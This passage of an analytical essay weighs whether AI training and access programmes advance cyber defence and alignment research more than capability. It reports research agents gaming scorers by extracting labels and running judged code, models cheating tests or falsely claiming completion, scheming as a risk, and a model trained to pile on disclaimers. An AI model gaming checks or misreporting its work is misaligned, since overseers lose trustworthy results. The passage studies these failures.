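The comparison between copies of a model can show whether this succeeds if one of the tests covers exploitation. Suppose a model starts with scores of 15 for patching and 10 for exploitation. Ordinary programming training raises one copy's scores to 22 and 15, while an equal amount of patching training raises another's to 35 and 16. The patching training added 13 more points for patching than ordinary training did, but only 1 more for exploitation. Figures like these would have made Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 4.5 fairly convincing.

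### Giving defenders access first

Developers can also favour defenders by controlling who uses a model. This doesn't require training that favours defence, so it can work even when the skills the model learns are equally useful for attack.

Anthropic chose this approach for Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at exploiting flaws worried the company more than its ability to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. In April, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In October it moved to a broader scheme that lets security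 professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had a Blue tier for general defence and a Red tier for authorised research into attacks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that trusted defenders should get advanced models before attackers use AI at scale. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with Blue users to follow, and offered GPT-6 Cyber to some Red customers. Exame reports that OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to essential services and organisations with few resources.

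Vetting is hard to get right. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, the journalist Tim Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a security hobbyist, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. In two hours he found a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, which he reported and the maintainers fixed. An attacker could probably have joined the same way. Justicz also thinks OpenAI later made Blue less useful for finding flaws. Stricter rules would keep out more attackers but also more people like Justicz, and OpenAI counts its participants only in the thousands.

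### How long the advantage lasts

Restricting one model helps only until attackers can get a similar one. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on AISI's simulated company network, where Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, three months after Project Glasswing began. Its safeguards make it harder for attackers to use this skill, but they aren't perfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused 59% of forbidden requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Separate filters catch some of the requests that the models don't refuse.

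Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a greater problem because users can remove their refusals. Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones in general. If the lag is the same for hacking, attackers could download a model like Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. That is a rough guess, since the lag for one skill may be quite different, and for finding flaws it may already be much shorter. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

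Seven months is enough time to fix one flaw. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). By convention, researchers give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, or wait about 45 days after a patch comes out so that users have time to install it.

The trouble is that there are thousands of flaws. Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the count as of May, and Anthropic (2026) gave new figures in November.

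| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers have patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Still open, as far as Anthropic knows | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Anthropic also had about 28,000 possible flaws that it hadn't reported and outside security firms hadn't reviewed. Anthropic probably hasn't counted every patch, and some of the reports will be false alarms, but several maintainers have asked it to slow down.

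Companies that repair their own code are much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for business customers, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Patch the Planet, which sends maintainers patches as well as reports, is somewhere in between. By late October it had 1,995 findings and 679 finished patches, and projects had accepted 466 patches, or 23% of the findings. That is a higher share than Anthropic's 12%, but the programmes count findings differently, so the comparison is weak evidence that ready-made patches help.

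For open-source software, the largest obstacle is now the delay before people put a protection to use (*w* in the earlier inequality). A training environment that makes models better at finding flaws doesn't shorten this delay and may lengthen it by adding more flaws to the queue.

### The case that defenders gained

The best example is Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla avoids most of the delays that volunteer maintainers face because it owns its code and can send updates directly to users.

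Other large organisations seem to have benefited too. Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Epoch AI counted publicly disclosed serious flaws from 21 major organisations, and the June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Some of these flaws were decades old, and attackers could have found them at any time.

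Fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs, once caused similar worries. Attackers did use them, but Carlini and colleagues consider them a critical part of defence today. They expect language models to favour defenders in the end as well, because developers will be able to remove flaws before releasing new software.

If general training was going to produce hacking skill anyway, the realistic alternative to restricted access was giving everyone access at once. Compared with that, even a few months' head start for the companies behind the main browsers and operating systems is valuable. This supports restricting access, but it doesn't show that training meant to favour defence helped.

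### The case that they didn't

Critics reply that finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. Anthropic reported how many serious flaws its partners had found but gave no matching total for fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, checked the published records. About five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed only 202.

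Garrity also found that the flaws were less serious than they looked. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Carlini and colleagues reported that security contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases, but Anthropic was paying those contractors, and maintainers know better how people use their software. In curl, a heavily tested tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

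As Epoch AI points out, more money may explain much of the rise in disclosed flaws, since the free credits paid for a lot of searching that nobody had done before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

Meanwhile, users have far more patches to install. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) cites a Google report that monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The same article describes an OpenAI run that produced 948 working exploits against Linux for about $1.2 million. Each would let somebody with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. OpenAI now advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with such an account on an out-of-date system can take full control of it. For people using those machines, the main question is whether the owners have installed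 fixes for all 948 flaws or OpenAI has only prepared them, and press accounts differ on this.

The critics are right that the totals exaggerate what defenders have gained, but wrong that the gain is close to zero, since Mozilla's fixes and the customers' 2,100 fixes are real. The evidence so far suggests that organisations with their own engineers and automatic updates are safer from the flaws these models find, while users of volunteer-run software may be in more danger for a year or more.

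### What would settle it

Data on harm would be the most useful. If defenders are ahead, losses from cyberattacks should fall below their earlier trend, especially losses from flaws that had no patch yet. If patches come out faster than people install them, attacks should increasingly use flaws that already have a patch. Investigators would need to record which flaw an attacker used and when its patch came out.

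Patch counts would also mean more if vendors reported how long a fix takes to reach, say, 90% of machines, and how soon after publication attackers have a working exploit. Those machines are protected in time only if the first period is shorter. Coordination alone can take a while. OpenAI's October 2026 post *Patch the Planet* describes two months of joint work on critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on.

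The security company Wiz had found the same PHP flaws independently, so attackers might have found them too. Every count above should be read in light of how often that would happen. If attackers would have found 5% of the flaws themselves, the 629 patches in Anthropic's programme fixed about 31 of those. If the rate is 40%, the patches fixed about 250, but attackers will also find nearly 1,800 of the 4,458 flaws that are still open. Researchers could estimate the rate by having separate teams search the same software and counting how many findings overlap.

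None of this would show whether Anthropic's training in 2025 favoured defenders. To answer that question, Anthropic would have to publish patching and exploitation scores for Sonnet 4.5 with and without the extra work, because nobody outside the company can run that comparison.

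## Judging a claim about automated alignment research

If AI agents could do alignment research well, the field would no longer depend on the few people who can do it now. A training environment that made this possible sooner might be the most useful one anyone could build. But the agents would need many of the skills that make AI more capable in general, so the environment would also speed up AI research, where spillover hastens danger more than it does anywhere else.

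### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues for using advanced AI labour differentially to strengthen safety progress (people's ability to develop more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (their ability to track how dangerous it is) and capability restraint (their ability to hold it back).

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), a later essay in the same series, applies this to alignment and describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable still. In the other, safe access to more capable AI helps people handle the next generation safely. Carlsmith is most afraid that the first loop will run fast while the second still depends on slow, scarce human researchers.

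Carlsmith proposes as a milestone AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", from the business term "minimum viable product". People would first have to align a much weaker research system, then use its help to work out how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith argues that this can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and thinks it is probably much easier.

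He sees three main ways automated alignment research could fail. People may be unable to tell good automated research from bad. The AI may be scheming, meaning it secretly works against its developers, for example by sabotaging the research or withholding its best ideas. Or people may not invest enough time, computing power and effort.

Training infrastructure could help most directly with the last of these. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to grade new work. AI systems also tend to be much better at tasks for which someone has developed interfaces, scaffolding and reinforcement learning. A company that builds environments for alignment research would be doing this work for alignment.

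Claims about automated alignment research are hard to judge because much of the work isn't specific to alignment. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that many alignment tasks are typical software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging complex code, using computing power and finding good training data. Someone training a model to flatter users less may spend most of the week on the same tasks as someone training it to be better at mathematics, so an environment that teaches those tasks is useful to both.

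### What an equal speed-up does

Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI is six years away and the safety research needed to handle it would take ten years. People would then have done 60% of the safety work when the danger arrives. If agents make capability research *y* times as fast and safety research *x* times as fast, that share becomes

0.6 × *x*/*y*.

| Case | Capability speed-up | Safety speed-up | Danger arrives after | Safety work done by then |
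|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1 | 1 | 6 years | 60% |
| Equal help | 4 | 4 | 1.5 years | 60% |
| More help for capability | 4 | 2 | 1.5 years | 30% |
| More help for safety | 4 | 8 | 1.5 years | All of it |

Equal help to safety and capability research leaves the share unchanged. It shortens the time between when the danger arrives and when the safety work is finished from four years to one. But capability researchers also make four years' worth of progress in that one year, so the AI systems that people can't yet handle become just as powerful as they would have over four years.

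If agents speed up capability research, any work they don't speed up has less time to finish. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law might have had time to spare before, but would now finish a year and a half too late. So a developer's claim that agents will make alignment research four times as fast describes an improvement only if capability research speeds up by less, or if calendar time doesn't matter.

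The ratio can also improve without better agents if safety research gets a larger share of the computing power. Suppose a laboratory raises safety's share of its research computing power from 5% to 20%, which cuts capability's share from 95% to 80%. If output is proportional to computing power, safety research goes four times as fast and capability research slows by 16%, so the ratio improves by a factor of 4.75. If returns diminish so that four times the computing power only doubles the output, the factor is still about 2.2. Few training environments could be expected to improve the ratio as much, and the laboratory can make this change simply by deciding to.

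These sums treat safety and capability as single quantities. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* called Carlsmith's one-dimensional "capability level" an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and the same applies to these sums. There may be no fixed amount of safety research after which the work is finished.

### Agents on a problem with a score

The first of two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme gave agents a problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to represent the human supervisor and a larger one to represent the system being supervised. The small model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the larger one has to learn as much as possible from those examples.

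The score is the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% after training on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. If the student instead reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of those points, for a score of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

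Part of this lead comes from the number of hours worked, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only about 112 hours. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search and the 0.97 is probably too high. Tests on other data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but lowered coding performance.

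When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified these entries, but only because they understood the problem well.

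A method for learning from weak supervision would help train models in any field where correct labels are scarce, as well as in safety research. Carlsmith himself calls scalable oversight central to capability research. The set-up of sandboxes, a forum and a scoring server is even more general, because researchers could replace the score with one for mathematical ability and leave almost everything else unchanged.

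### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The second study is better evidence that agents can improve safety without improving capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduces it in a small model with public weights.

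An agent reads earlier research, proposes a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also based on Claude, checks the code for forbidden shortcuts such as copying answers from a stronger model. The method is then used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the program calculates the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes. It combines these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero. This forces the agents to improve the behaviour in several settings at once. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

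For all ten failures, the top method improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the behaviour in nearly all of the tests with Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to provoke misconduct.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly worsened general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following. This check is fairly lenient, because a method fails only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lies entirely below the original model's interval. On a test of 500 questions with scores around 70%, for example, a drop of nearly eight points could pass. The check also covers only losses of capability, though half an hour of training on honesty or refusals is unlikely to bring large gains.

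The comparison with human researchers is the most striking result and the one that must be interpreted most carefully. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had previously published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

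But the researchers wrote down one idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented, and never saw a result, whereas the agents could try a method, see its score and revise it. The agents' figure is also partly luck, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which suggests that a first attempt without feedback often fails, whether a person or an agent makes it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

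The two studies found different effects from human guidance. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each began with a different, vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon converged on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents with a researcher's idea, even when each of five agents got a different one. Their agents already had a survey of the literature, which may have given them enough direction.

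In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, while Anthropic's full training has to address many problems the audit doesn't cover. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better.

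The agents made differential progress on the small models, which became safer with little change in capability. That doesn't show that improving the agents themselves would also be differential progress. Their research skill came from Opus 4.8, which is good at many kinds of research, and an environment that improves this skill may speed up capability research as much as safety research.

### Questions without a score

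Many research questions don't have benchmarks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the questions, and the papers' authors graded the output.

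The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on a paper that answers their question differently. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' study is informative. The agents could write the code and run the experiments in both cases, but they did well when a program measured which ideas were working and badly when they had to judge this for themselves.

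Kirgis and colleagues' result suggests that, for now, automation will speed up alignment and capability research roughly to the extent that each field's work comes with a score. It doesn't show that alignment research is harder to automate than capability research, because they tested AI research in general.

### What laboratories measure

AI companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

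In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the total doesn't show whether safety research gained more than capability research. Suppose safety makes up 10% of the company's research. A total of 26% could then mean that Claude leads 26% of both kinds, 80% of safety research and 20% of capability research, or 8% of safety research and 28% of capability research. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by publishing separate figures, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

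Staff surveys are no better as evidence. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its employees' use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. In earlier research, METR had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

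A direct test would give the same agents the same budget for two sets of problems, one from alignment research and one from capability research, and have human teams work on both sets under the same conditions. If the human teams take 20 days on each set and the agents take 4 days on alignment and 2 on capability, the speed-ups are fivefold and tenfold, and using the agents equally in both fields would set safety back relative to capability. Someone selling an environment for alignment research could run the test before and after training agents in it, to see which speed-up increases more. The problems would have to be typical of each field, including those that are hard to grade.

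### Why alignment research is harder to grade

The main objection to automating alignment research is that reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to measure, and success is easier to measure in capability research than in alignment research. Capability researchers can check whether a benchmark score went up, but alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful AI would behave well in a situation where misbehaviour would be catastrophic, and nobody can safely create that situation to find out.

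Suppose agents do any work that has a reliable score ten times as fast as people and don't help with anything else. If 80% of capability work and 50% of alignment work has such a score, capability research goes 3.6 times as fast and alignment research only 1.8 times. In the earlier example, the share of safety work done in time falls from 60% to 31%. If the agents are a hundred times as fast as people, it falls to 25%, because the half of alignment research without a reliable score still goes at human speed. These percentages are invented, but if alignment research has more work without a reliable score than capability research does, faster agents alone make alignment's relative position worse.

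*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at AISI, makes the fullest version of the objection. It argues that even if the agents aren't scheming, the plan could end with people confidently deploying a dangerous AI.

One concern about automated alignment research is that it includes tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An example is deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a much more capable model. If people grade such work, training rewards whatever convinces them, and the errors that remain will be the ones they are worst at noticing.

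Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

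Sound papers can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the risk is about 5%. Agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

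John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a blunter version of the argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He thinks early AIs that do research are more likely to cause disaster by producing "slop" than by scheming. In his scenario, people ask these AIs how to align a stronger system, get a wrong answer that looks right to them, and build the system. If he is right, a training environment that makes agents' research more convincing but no more correct is harmful.

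### How much of the objection stands

Carlsmith accepts much of this but divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. Some is what he calls normal science, where people judge experiments and hypotheses against data, or check mathematics. The rest is conceptual research, such as working out which threats to expect or whether a safety argument holds. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

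Much alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith's examples include inducing a model to fake good behaviour and tracing the internal steps behind a false explanation. In some ways, this work is easier to evaluate than biology, because researchers can look inside a model, rerun it as often as they like and get results at computer speed. The experiments also often need less computing power than capability research does. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating this work, and hopes the automated researchers can then develop better ways of checking conceptual alignment research.

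He also takes some comfort from businesses wanting reliable AI work in many fields where work is hard to grade, since they will pay to solve the problem. He acknowledges that this comfort is limited. The solutions may come too late, and while a failed training run wastes time and money, a mistaken argument that a powerful AI is safe may leave no chance to correct it. This commercial demand also weakens a developer's claim of differential progress, since others would have supplied the same solutions and capability researchers would use them too.

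A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that the difference between the fields may be permanent, because people can ultimately judge capability by revenue or by how many chips the economy produces, but can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinion. If that difference is inherent to the problem, no amount of effort will remove it. The argument is most persuasive about the final decision to trust a very powerful system, and less so about the many smaller questions researchers have to answer first, some of which have answers that can be checked.

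Chen and colleagues raise a more practical concern, that alignment will improve more slowly than capability even if it never stops improving. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training. Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take far longer to test.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to environments that add tasks to the part of alignment that is already easy to grade. If 80% of alignment work had a reliable score instead of 50%, its speed-up in the calculation above would match that of capability research. So a reliable way to grade alignment work that nobody can grade now would improve the ratio more than another thousand tasks about jailbreaks.

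### Training on questions with known answers

One way to get such a grader is to use questions whose answers people know but the agent doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training models to predict the results of alignment experiments. For example, the agent might read that researchers trained a model to write insecure code, then estimate how often that model will give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The grader compares the estimate with the published figure, so persuasive writing doesn't raise the score. If the experiment is more recent than the agent's training data, the agent can't have memorised the result.

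An agent that accurately predicts the results of experiments on models may have learned something about why models behave as they do. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that training an agent to make these predictions is only as good as the experiments used. If a test meant to measure honesty instead measures whether a model recognises that it is being tested, an agent can learn to predict the scores perfectly without learning anything about honesty.

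Training agents to predict experimental results also helps capability research. Chen and colleagues want agents that can forecast whether a training method will work before anyone tries it, and a capability researcher planning an expensive experiment would want the same forecast. An agent's builder can check for this overlap by also testing the trained agent on the results of capability experiments. If its predictions improve equally for alignment and capability experiments, it has mostly learned to predict machine-learning experiments in general.

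Researchers can also use known answers to test human oversight instead of training the agent. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. If they can, their method of supervision works at least where they couldn't have judged the answer alone. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for alignment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

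Such tests are closer to the hard part of alignment research than most benchmarks are, and they measure how often people are fooled. But they still require somebody to know the answer, so trusting an agent on questions nobody can answer means assuming that what worked on checkable questions carries over. Carlsmith would look for evidence of this by training agents on easy problems and seeing how quickly their performance falls on harder ones that people can still check. A scheming agent could pass all of these tests and behave differently afterwards, so he thinks detecting and preventing scheming is especially important.

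## How laboratories, funders and governments decide whether to proceed

The companies that train the most capable models have published rules for deciding when to go ahead, which mostly concern whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough. A training run can pass on both counts and still speed up capability research more than safety research.

### Why a company worried about AI builds it

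Anthropic's original justification, given in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, was that safety researchers need very capable models to study and to test their methods on. The company generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

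Keeping research secret reduces copying by other developers but no other kind of spillover. An unpublished training environment still makes its developer's own models more capable, and rivals can learn a good deal from a product once it is on sale.

Secrecy can also hold back safety, since a fault in one company's training environments probably exists in others'. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how flawed environments had taught its models to cheat. Publishing this helps rivals train better-behaved models, and probably more capable ones too, because a model that earns its reward by cheating doesn't learn to do the task.

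### What Anthropic's policy requires

Earlier versions of Anthropic's main rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

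GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place commitments that a company won't follow. It holds that the benefit of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first version.

Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a risk report on its deployed models and some internal ones, explaining whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". If it thinks AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with its competitors and describe any benefits of advancing the frontier, including its "ability to contribute to AI safety research". If the argument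 about other developers plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

This requirement is the closest the policy comes to a test of differential progress, but it requires only a description of benefits. Anthropic could meet it by listing interpretability results that a new model made possible, without estimating how much the model had sped up capability research. As with RLHF, if others would soon have built a similar model, safety researchers could have studied that one instead.

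Anthropic measures the speed of AI progress in one part of the policy, the threshold for models that automate research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if there is "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a year's progress is normally equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a year's progress at the doubled rate would be equivalent to using about 81 times as much.

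In July, Anthropic clarified that its threshold refers to the observed rate of progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the usual rate, but help from AI restored it. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been otherwise, yet the threshold hasn't been reached. Anthropic defines it this way because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the old trend might just continue. The test is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves out counterfactual acceleration, which claims of differential progress depend on. The policy also has no matching measure for safety research.

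Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances. If it has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control before going further. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them. It has not promised to pause in a close race with careless rivals, though it remains free to do so. A supplier that sells the same environments to every laboratory may therefore weaken the first commitment by making a clear lead less likely.

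### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets limits by capability. Astra reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity because of what the model could do to well-protected systems, and OpenAI approved its release because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither judgement depends on how much the model helps defenders or safety researchers.

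OpenAI's statements of principle focus more on how safety compares with capability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of what they can do. A developer that applied this literally would have to measure safety and capability on comparable scales and show that safety was ahead. The statement includes no method for doing this.

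Since September, OpenAI has wanted developers to justify training models as well as releasing them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is an organised argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. Safety cases are already used for aircraft and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats them as an aspiration for AI training because new abilities make models harder to analyse. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. These concern whether a run is safe, so a developer of protective environments would need a separate argument that the run is worth doing.

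Legal requirements focus largely on finished models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, in some cases, of internal models that might get around human oversight. These assessments take place after the training environments have already affected the model.

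Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is a research plan, not a rule about when to train. It concentrates on misuse by people and on misaligned models. For misalignment, it proposes better training and supervision, with monitoring and restricted access in case they fail. It also suggests that AI may have to do more of the safety work if it greatly accelerates research and leaves people little time to respond. That is a reason to want automated safety research early, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular training environment is useful.

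### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly stopped or reversed parts of their training because of infrastructure faults. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the trouble.

| Time | What the company did | What let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | It changed the environments and restarted from an earlier copy |
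| April | Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month | It rebuilt the system and certified each repaired environment again |
| July to August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | It strengthened isolation and expanded monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It put new safety and security requirements in place |
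| Summer | Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for several weeks | It added a monitor, though some environments stayed paused |
| September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | It barred internet access and tested the new defences, then resumed on 1 October |

The problem in February began when the model, trained in some environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had none. It also learned to pile on disclaimers because an environment meant to encourage honesty rewarded them, which continued until Anthropic looked at the output. This second failure is relevant to any developer who sells honesty environments.

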